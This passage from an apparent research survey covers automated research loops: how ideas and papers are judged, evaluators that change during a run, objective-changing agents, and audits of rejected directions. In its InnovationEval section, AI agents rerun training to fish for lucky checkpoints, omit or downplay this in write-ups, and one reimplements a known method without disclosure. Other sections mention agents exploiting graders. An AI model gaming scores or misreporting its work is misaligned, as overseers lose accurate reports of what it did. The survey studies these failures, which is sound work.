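People also find it hard to rate ideas that nobody has tried. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. Expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews. The table compares their ratings with those that experts gave the same ideas before anyone had tried them, on a scale of 1 to 10.

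| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at the start and lower at the end, although the final differences are too small to be conclusive with 43 projects. But the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

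Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the method would work. Once they could see results, they noticed missing baselines, weak experiments and heavy computing requirements. The researchers had changed some experimental details, such as replacing planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

The early ratings were also poor at ranking ideas within each group. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.57 and 0.32. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and newer models may write better ones. Still, a loop that chose ideas by their early ratings would have selected more ideas from one group, though that group turned out no better than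 the other.

### Automated paper review

Even finished work can be hard to review, because a paper may not describe its experiments accurately. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents produce 117 computer science papers and reviewed them in different ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to the ICLR conference.

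Other AI reviewers, which could also read the code and logs, gave scores 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. The team inspected the papers itself and found claims that did not match the experiments in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. It judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

The team also tested the manuscript-only reviewer on 200 human papers, half of them accepted by ICLR. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than the rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them 0.25 points higher. The human gap is large partly because the conference bases its decisions on those scores. Going by the tone of its reviews, the automated reviewer would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

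Suppose a conference accepts 32 of every 100 submissions, about the rate at ICLR. The automated reviewer would accept about 60 of the 100, including 24 of the 32 that people chose. Used as a first filter, it would remove about 40 submissions, including the other eight, which are a quarter of the papers that people chose.

AI reviews can help find errors. Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy and research suggestions. A loop can act on a specific criticism, for instance by running a missing baseline, without using the reviewer's overall score to decide which directions to keep.

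Some studies report that model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but this comparison favours the judges when they are scored against an average of experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's scores. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts, who had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. A third expert of the same quality should have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average, so the judges were slightly worse than another expert would be. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the fairer comparison with individual reviewers and finds that they agree more with each other than with the best model, though their average correlation with each other was only 0.186.

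### Whether model judges penalise novelty

The most direct test does not support the familiarity hypothesis. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared review scores with a measure of how unusual each paper's combination of ideas was. The correlation was slightly positive for most models, at about 0.04 to 0.10, and −0.10 for human reviewers. These correlations are all weak, but they provide no evidence that the models were harder on novel papers than people were.

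Model judges seem to avoid extreme ratings. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified any idea in the lowest novelty category. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds that models often reason about novelty much as people do, but then give a medium rating anyway. Avoiding extremes makes judges lenient towards weak ideas and gives outstanding ideas little advantage over ordinary ones.

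*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found something similar with 300 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers rated the papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the three models did. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the papers chosen for talks comparatively low ratings. Those papers aren't necessarily the most novel, so this is only indirect evidence about novelty.

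The judges' opinions also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models on papers whose originality human reviewers had agreed on. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Removing a warning against crediting trivial ideas lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 6.7 points and raised that of GPT-5.4 by 10 points. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little. A study that finds a novelty penalty with one prompt might therefore not find it with another.

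There is better evidence that models overrate the novelty of model-written ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked LLM judges to compare research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers and say which were less obvious. Two human experts did the same for 50 pairs.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
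|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it wrote five questions for each comparison and only the best one counted. The two experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs, but both preferred the published questions overall and found many of GPT-5.5's questions too narrow.

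A bias towards AI-written work in general is less certain. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers scored AI-written project proposals about a point higher than human ones, but the study had only 32 proposals. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews that attributes a similar preference to differences in quality. If the bias is real, a loop that uses the same model to propose and judge ideas could favour the kinds of ideas that model usually proposes over unfamiliar directions.

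### Novelty in human review

Human reviewers may also penalise novelty. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which gave 2,130 evaluations. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to a reviewer's own field, perhaps because experts notice more faults.

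Because reviewers were assigned at random, harsher reviewers can't be the explanation. The novel proposals may still have been worse, and we can't rule this out because nobody can assign novelty at random and most of the proposals were never carried out.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research articles from 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become part of the 1% most cited, but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their citation counts varied more. Training a judge on early citations, or testing it against them, could therefore favour judges that undervalue novel work.

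*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found no clear bias for or against disruptive papers in reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It compared 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected submissions, using citations to measure how much each later changed the course of research. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and 10.3% of the rejected papers ranked in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. The reviewers seem to have failed to identify disruptive papers rather than penalised them.

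### Ways to protect new directions

Ji and Ding found that judges without the loop's history were the least accurate late in a run. This is evidence against the proposal to hide the history so that past successes can't influence the judge. It makes more sense to hide which idea belongs to the incumbent, which model wrote it and what other reviewers thought, because a judge doesn't need that information to compare two ideas. The history given to the judge should include relevant failures.

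A loop can also **score prospects separately from present merit** by having the judge rate how good the current version is, then how much better the direction could become. Sinhahajari and colleagues give some reason to ask the judge separate questions. Gemini greatly preferred GPT-5.5's research questions when asked which were less obvious. But when it rated how narrowly each question was tied to its source papers, it gave GPT-5.5's questions a worse average than the published ones (1.35 compared with 0.47, where 0 is best), in line with the experts' complaint.

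The early ratings in Si and colleagues' study predicted later results poorly, so a high score for prospects justifies running a few trials but not replacing the incumbent. The loop can then check whether high-scoring directions improve faster than the others, and stop using the score if they don't.

**Disagreement among judges** can show where a test would be most informative. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a version of this to screen grant proposals. A language model flags proposals as weak, and two experts look at them quickly. The foundation rejects a flagged proposal without a full review only if both experts agree with the model.

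Agreement among judges means little if they make the same mistakes. If three judges each wrongly reject a good idea 30% of the time, all three reject it 2.7% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time when their mistakes are identical. Panels of language models probably share more of their mistakes than panels of people do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. Asking one model to play several characters may not help either. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six grant proposals and found that the panel did no better than a single review.

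Disagreement can also be too common to be useful. If rewording the question changes half the verdicts, as it sometimes did for Sternlicht and colleagues, a loop that tests every disputed idea will save hardly any compute.

The last option is to **choose some proposals by lottery**. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between applications it can't separate on quality. A loop could remove proposals that are unsafe or can't run, let the judge choose most of the rest, and pick a few at random from those the judge turned down. The first filter should remove only unsafe or unrunnable proposals, because a judge that also removes "unpromising" ideas then brings back any bias the lottery was meant to avoid.

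The number of successes lost by choosing some ideas by lottery depends on how good the judge is. Suppose a loop can run ten ideas per round, and 20% of the judge's choices succeed compared with 10% of ideas drawn at random. Giving two of the ten places to a lottery lowers the expected number of successes per round from 2.0 to 1.8, but it also produces results for ideas that the judge rejected. If ten rounds test 20 such ideas and none succeeds, researchers can be fairly confident that the true success rate of rejected ideas is below 14%. If four or five succeed, the judge is probably doing no better than chance.

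Each winner of the lottery also needs a guaranteed number of trials, or keep-or-revert will still reject a slow starter like direction B.

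## Revising the evaluator during the run

A score or judge that works well early in a run can become useless as the candidates improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote papers and the same AI reviewer judged them throughout the run. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish good writers from better ones.

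A fixed evaluator's errors also go uncorrected, and a long search tends to find them. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a search for bright fluorescent proteins that used a trained model's predictions as its score. As the search moved away from the proteins in the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

If the evaluator changes during the run, a rising score may only mean that the standard has fallen, and scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. In an informal account of their work, Iacob and colleagues compare a fixed evaluator to a ceiling, and one that changes freely to having no floor.

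*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evaluator fixed and instead has a language model rewrite the search strategy when progress stalls. This can help a stuck search, but not if the evaluator gives every strong candidate the same score.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues' system takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and, like it, uses lineage scores (clade metaproductivity) to choose what to build on. Each entry in its archive is a folder of code containing a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a paper reviewer), and an agent that edits the folder.

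A run consists of epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen reviewer scores every writer, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, edits to the folders also produce new reviewers. The loop tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 human-written papers, 50 accepted and 50 rejected. For proof graders, it is 100 human-graded solutions to Olympiad problems.

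At the end of an epoch, the loop ranks the current reviewer and its challengers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the anchor. The estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + correct answers, 1 + wrong answers)

The reviewer with the highest estimate serves for the next epoch, and the current one stays if there is a tie.

Suppose the current reviewer is right on 80 of 100 cases, which gives an estimate of about 73%. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 has a higher success rate but an estimate of only 64%, so the current reviewer stays. If the challenger reaches 45 of 50, its estimate rises to about 80% and it replaces the current reviewer.

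The rule guards against small samples, but it can still promote a challenger on a small gain that could easily be luck. If both reviewers have judged all 100 cases, for example, 81 correct answers beat 80. Choosing the best of many challengers makes lucky promotions more likely, for the same reason that a keep-or-revert loop overstates its best score. A stricter rule would require the lower confidence bound on the challenger's lead over the incumbent to be above zero.

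### Erasing old scores

When the loop replaces its reviewer, it erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the lineage scores. It keeps results that don't depend on the reviewer, such as whether a program passed its tests. It also keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can judge them without the writer having to produce them again.

An invented example shows why erasing old scores matters. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 90 of writer A's 100 papers and 70 of writer B's. A stricter new reviewer accepts 4 of A's next 20 papers and 10 of B's. If the loop pools all the scores, A still leads by 78% to 67%. At these rates, B would catch up only after the new reviewer had judged about 67 papers from each writer. If the loop erases the old scores, B leads by 50% to 20%.

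Iacob and colleagues tested this with a control run that kept the old scores. After each replacement, the archive's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.90 with its previous ranking, so the new reviewers hardly affected the search. Replacements also stopped as outdated scores accumulated. In the runs that erased scores, the correlation settled well below 1, although the best family of agents survived.

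The control shows that a new evaluator has little influence if the old scores remain, but not that the new rankings were better. The final reviewer was right on 95.0% of its anchor cases with erasure and 92.9% without, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

Erasing old scores can also give a wrongly rejected candidate another chance. A writer with 2 acceptances in 20 has an estimated success rate of about 14%. Without those scores, the estimate returns to the starting value of 50%, and the loop is much more likely to try the writer again. But the loop rescores old candidates only when the search returns to them, so the new reviewer will never score some of them.

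### The cost of rescoring

Replacing the evaluator can force the loop to rescore everything that depended on the old one. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. The table gives the most old scores the loop might have to replace over a whole run, if every checkpoint introduces a new evaluator and the loop rescores the whole archive each time.

| When the loop can replace the evaluator | Checkpoints | Scores to replace |
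|---|---|---|
| After every evaluation | 12,288 | 75.5 million |
| Every 100 evaluations | 122 | 750,300 |
| Every 1,000 evaluations | 12 | 78,000 |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8, … 8,192 evaluations | 14 | 16,383 |

The Red Queen system uses the last schedule, in which each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before. For a budget of *B* evaluations, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … < 2*B*

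so doubling the budget roughly doubles the maximum cost. With evenly spaced checkpoints, it would roughly quadruple. The actual cost is lower because the system rescores candidates only when it needs them.

The disadvantage of this schedule is that the evaluator stays fixed for the last third of the run, after the final checkpoint at 8,192 evaluations. If the agents discover a way to exploit it soon after that checkpoint, they can keep doing so until the run ends.

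### Results on coding

Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, their best agent passed 71.7% of the held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for the fixed search, and their search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to find it. The accuracy gap is only three tasks out of 166, so the reduction in tokens is the more important result. Both searches ran the benchmark's tests, but the Red Queen system also used an AI code reviewer, which needs much less computation than a full coding session.

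On a harder benchmark, DeepSWE, the scores were 82.1% and 75.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 28. The loop replaced its code reviewer 11 times in this run, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. On patches judged by both the last reviewer and an earlier one, the last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors, but it also accepted only 47% of the correct ones, compared with 89%.

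The search found its best coder long before it adopted this reviewer, so the reviewer's accuracy can't explain the coder's lead. Work on the reviewer may instead have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected either parts that the two shared or both roles at once.

Another experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the loop added larger obstacles as the run went on. The best agents then had to write rewards for jumping, which the search had never tested. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without them.

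### What the acceptance rates measure

The largest gains were in paper writing. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer, and the table shows the percentage each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's published prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
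| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The result holds without the system's own reviewer, with means of 25.7% and 43.7% for the first and last writers. But the best writer used five times as many search tokens as the writer in the middle column, and its lead of 1.7 points is well within the margin of error.

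It is much less clear that the papers were better. The same writer's acceptance rate ranges from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same language model as the writers, so they may share blind spots. No human experts scored the papers. The writers drafted them from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so a higher acceptance rate is evidence of more persuasive writing, not better research. The earlier study of 117 AI-written papers found that a reviewer that reads only the manuscript can overrate weak research.

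The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. Three AI graders marked each prover's solutions to 20 Olympiad problems out of 7.

| Prover | Mean score | Mean without the Red Queen grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best Red Queen prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The Red Queen prover has the highest mean only if its own grader is on the panel. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. It may be the most accurate of the three, since it agreed most closely with human grades on a separate test, or the prover may have learned to write what this grader rewards. The hand-built system still produced the most solutions with full marks.

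### Making the reviewer stricter

Changing the evaluator also lets a loop correct a known bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A challenger's score became

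½ × accuracy on good human papers + ¼ × accuracy on poor human papers + ¼ × share of the collected AI papers rejected

The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on held-out human papers, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer in the same run. With 50 good papers in the test set, these figures imply that the winning reviewer rejected 19 good papers and accepted 1 bad one, while the earlier reviewer rejected 12 good papers and accepted 4 bad ones.

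The correction therefore reduced false acceptances and increased false rejections. It also treated every AI-written paper in the collection as wrongly accepted by the old reviewer. If some of those papers deserved acceptance, the loop rewarded new reviewers for rejecting good work.

### Early verdicts that persist

Past verdicts can still influence a loop after its scores are erased. Ding (2026) argues in *Scaling Science* that if a loop records a low simulation score as a failure, its language models will read that verdict in later rounds and become less likely to propose the candidate, even if the candidate has never been tested in a real experiment. Ding doesn't test this claim, but it fits the evidence that agents rely heavily on their own records of past work.

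The Red Queen system may be open to the same problem. Before editing a folder, the editing agent reads the transcripts and training results of the folder's ancestors. Erasure removes old scores from the statistics that guide the search, but the transcripts and results may still contain judgments from a reviewer the loop has since replaced.

Ding recommends storing easily reproduced predictions in long-term memory only if a decision depended on them. Those records should include the evaluator version and the data behind the result. A later agent can judge when to look again from "scored 0.42 in a five-minute test with evaluator version 3", but not from "failed". If version 3 later turns out to be faulty, the loop can find every rejection that relied on it.

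It also helps to record why a candidate was rejected, because the reason may not apply to another use. In Ding's hypothetical example, a battery laboratory rejects a compound because too little of it dissolves. Another laboratory needs a compound that can carry electrons in a glucose sensor, where a much lower concentration is enough. If the first laboratory recorded its reason, the second can see that the objection doesn't apply.

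### Correcting a proxy with real results

Liu and colleagues' Janus system revises its evaluators for a different reason. Real tests may take hours or days, so a language model writes small programs that predict a candidate's real score, and the system fits their parameters to the real results so far. It favours predictors that rank the best candidates near the top over those with the smallest average error. After each batch of real results, it refits the predictors and rescores the candidates waiting for a real test. A candidate can become the incumbent, or a parent of new candidates, only after a real test.

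Across five engineering and scientific design tasks, Janus reached 99% of the final improvement of a baseline that ran a real evaluation on every candidate, and it used 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average.

Requiring a real test protects the loop from false acceptances but not from false rejections. If a predictor gives a high score to a candidate that turns out badly, the system reduces that predictor's influence on similar candidates. But a good candidate with a low score usually doesn't get a real test, so the system has no result with which to correct the predictor. Janus partly compensates by also giving priority to candidates that are novel or hard to predict, and by sending some new candidates straight to a real test.

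### Agents that change the objective

The Red Queen system changes who judges the work, while SAGA changes what the work is supposed to achieve. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, start from a goal in plain language, such as designing a safe and potent antibiotic, and a few initial objectives. Four modules then work in turn:

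- The optimiser searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives.
- The analyser looks at trends in the scores, inspects individual candidates and reports problems.
- The planner uses the report to add objectives or change their weights.
- The implementer writes code to compute any new objective, or tells the planner that it can't do so reliably.

Scientists can choose how much control to keep. In co-pilot mode, they can revise both the analysis and the new objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in autopilot mode they give no input on either.

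In the antibiotic project, a version with fixed objectives found molecules with high predicted activity but poor drug-likeness (resemblance to known drugs). In SAGA's autopilot mode, the analyser detected that the two measures conflicted and that many top molecules contained groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner added an objective for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and more of the resulting molecules passed the team's checks. However, the comparison favours SAGA because some of the objectives it added closely resemble those checks.

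Laboratory tests provide more independent evidence. Four of 28 molecules stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. In a second project, three of 24 designed nanobodies (small antibodies) bound to their target. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (*p* = 0.03), while none of the individual measures did so significantly. With only three binders, this is weak evidence for the new score. The team tested only SAGA's designs in the laboratory, so the results don't show that fixed objectives would have produced fewer successes.

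The written goal is the only fixed limit on how far SAGA's objectives can move. In a project to design magnets without rare-earth elements, the semi-pilot planner introduced a new measure of supply risk in the third round that could replace the one the scientists had chosen. Du and colleagues think the new measure may be better, and they may be right, but an agent could justify an easier objective in much the same way. It is probably safest to let such a system propose objectives freely and have a person approve any that replace the original ones. SAGA also can't add an objective that no program can compute, so it may miss a direction whose main advantage would show up only in an experiment.

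### What an anchor can't measure

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets their evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to distinctions already in the anchor.

Suppose an anchor contains 100 past methods, all variants of familiar ones, and an evaluator must predict which of them worked. Evaluator E predicts 80 correctly and rejects anything unfamiliar. Evaluator F also predicts 80 correctly, but it can recognise a promising unfamiliar direction. They tie, so if E is the current evaluator, it stays. If F makes one more mistake on the familiar methods, it loses outright. The loop can adopt a more accurate evaluator in each of many epochs and still reject every unfamiliar method.

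An anchor based on human decisions can have this limit built in. If conference reviewers miss disruptive papers, as the earlier study of ICLR submissions suggests, an AI reviewer that matches their decisions perfectly will miss them too.

Iacob and colleagues propose adding further objectives and using the anchor as a guardrail. Their one example for paper reviewers, the collection of AI-written papers, rewards only rejection. A collection of good papers that earlier reviewers had rejected would reward acceptance, but somebody would first have to find out which rejected papers were good.

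## Testing a loop for wrongly rejected directions

A team has to work on some rejected candidates again to find out which were good. In an audit, the team does this with a random sample of the loop's past rejections. In a planted-direction test, the team gives the loop a chance to discover a direction the team already knows is better, then checks whether it finds and keeps that direction.

### How to audit rejections

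An audit has five steps:

1. Log every rejection with its score, the evaluator version, the trial length and the reason. Save the code as well, since a keep-or-revert loop may otherwise lose it.
2. Draw a random sample from the log. The agent shouldn't choose the sample, because it may pick the kinds of ideas it already favours.
3. Decide on a number of extra trials in advance, and give that many to every candidate in the sample.
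4. Compare the best version of each candidate with the incumbent, using new runs of both. The comparison should measure the target, or come as close to it as the team can afford.
5. Count the candidates that win.

The incumbent should get as many extra trials as the retested direction, so that ordinary tuning can't explain a win. Candidates that crashed belong in the log too, since a good idea can fail because of a bug. If the loop tried one idea 50 times with different settings, it is better to group the rejections by direction and sample the directions.

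Besides scores, the log can hold unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations, which would help whoever has to develop a candidate months later. The robot-navigation loop in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) keeps both in structured records.

### A worked example

Suppose a loop has rejected 400 candidates. The team samples 40 of them and gives each nine more trials, for a total of 360, and two of the candidates overtake the incumbent. The team therefore estimates that 5% of the rejections, or about 20, were wrong. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 17%, or from 2 candidates to nearly 70.

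An error rate of 5% means that 5% of the rejected candidates were better, so the loop can still miss most of the good ones. If it has accepted ten better candidates and wrongly rejected another 20, it has missed two thirds of the good candidates.

The two wins may also be luck. If the final comparison has a 5% chance of favouring a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent, two out of 40 such candidates would win on average. The team should therefore rerun both winners and the incumbent several more times, which takes few trials.

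However, the audit misses directions that need more than nine extra trials. It would catch direction B from the earlier example, which reaches 86.3 on its tenth trial while the incumbent stays at 85. A direction that closes a twentieth of its remaining distance per trial, instead of a tenth, would only be at 80 by then. The audit would count it as a correct rejection, even though it would overtake the incumbent on its eighteenth trial.

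### When an audit is worth its cost

In Karpathy's loop, 360 five-minute trials take 30 hours on one graphics processor. Amazon's system is more compute-intensive, and an iteration took 9 to 19 hours, so 360 iterations would take 135 to 285 days if run one after another. An audit of this size is practical only when trials are short or the team can run many at once.

An audit also finds better methods, which can make up for some or all of the trials it uses. Two winners from 360 trials is one per 180, the same rate as testing new directions when one in 20 is like B. At that rate, an audit is a reasonable use of trials once the incumbent has almost stopped improving and plenty of budget remains. But the confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,500 trials per winner.

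The estimate is most valuable if the same evaluator will guide many later runs, but it has little value if the team would keep the evaluator regardless of the result.

Smaller audits can detect only serious problems. If a team samples ten candidates and none wins, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. If it samples 40 and none wins, the rate could still be as high as about 7%. To be confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 candidates with no winner, or almost 2,700 trials.

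If returns diminish, the team can avoid some trials by using the stopping rule from rising bandits, which is to drop a candidate that couldn't catch the incumbent even if it kept improving at its latest rate. Noisy scores make this rule less safe, because one unlucky trial can make a promising candidate look as if it has stopped improving.

### Sampling near misses more heavily

A candidate that almost beat the incumbent seems more likely to have been wrongly rejected than one that scored far below it. A team can therefore sample near misses more heavily, but it then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

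Suppose 100 of the 400 rejected candidates were near misses. The team samples 30 of these and 10 of the other 300. Each near miss in the sample represents about 3.3 candidates, while each of the others represents 30. If two of the 40 win, the estimate depends on which group they came from.

| Where the two winners came from | Estimated wrong rejections | Share of all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both were near misses | 7 | 1.7% |
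| One from each group | 33 | 8.3% |
| Both scored far below the incumbent | 60 | 15% |

Dividing 2 by 40 would give 5% in all three cases, which is wrong in each.

Sampling near misses more heavily is a good way to find candidates that lost through bad luck in a noisy test, but it is poor at finding slow starters. B's first score was 12.5 points below the incumbent's, so B would be in the lightly sampled group. If none of the ten candidates sampled from that group wins, up to 26% of the group, or 78 candidates, could still be wrong rejections. A team mainly worried about new directions should sample evenly, or sample more heavily from candidates that were improving quickly when the loop dropped them.

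### Planting a better direction

An audit covers only ideas that the agent proposed, but a planted-direction test can also detect a loop whose agent never proposes the right idea. The team chooses an improvement that the agent doesn't know about, starts the loop from the older method, and checks whether the final version includes the improvement or something equally good.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar test on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, and their score was the share of that gap they closed. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

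Planted answers can also be published findings. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published papers and withheld the experiments and conclusions. One question was how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. Accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end, and lowest when it is in the middle. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were correct with how many of the published findings it recovered.

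The planted direction should start behind the incumbent, or the test will be too easy. The team should also plant decoys that start slowly and never catch up. Otherwise, a loop that keeps everything would pass.

Even a good test that plants directions already known to be better has a bias. People know these directions are better only because somebody persisted with them and an evaluator eventually accepted them, so they are probably easier to recognise than better directions nobody has found yet.

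### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, an evaluation from the research group Epoch AI that comes close to a planted-direction test. The hidden improvement was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Without internet access, they had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

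Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based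 on.

Two newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Its implementation may have been faulty. If so, the experiments correctly showed that this version didn't work, even though rejecting a direction known to work looks like the mistake an audit is meant to find.

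### Six approaches in fourteen hours

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits.

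The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the engineering was competent and the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial data. The agents started with the most ambitious hypothesis each time, so a series of quick rejections left them with the least interesting one.

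One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other had to design a detector that warns when one kind of model for tabular data has become unreliable on new data. It rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it argued that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for this purpose and spent the rest of the project on a paper about that negative result.

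*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the researchers who had set the question, presents a detector that does use the model's internal workings. The detector retrains the last part of the model to disagree with its own predictions on the new data while staying accurate on familiar data. If the new data is very different, the model can do both, and this sets off the alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat the alternatives at detecting harmful changes. The agent's general conclusion was therefore wrong, although its six approaches may all have deserved rejection.

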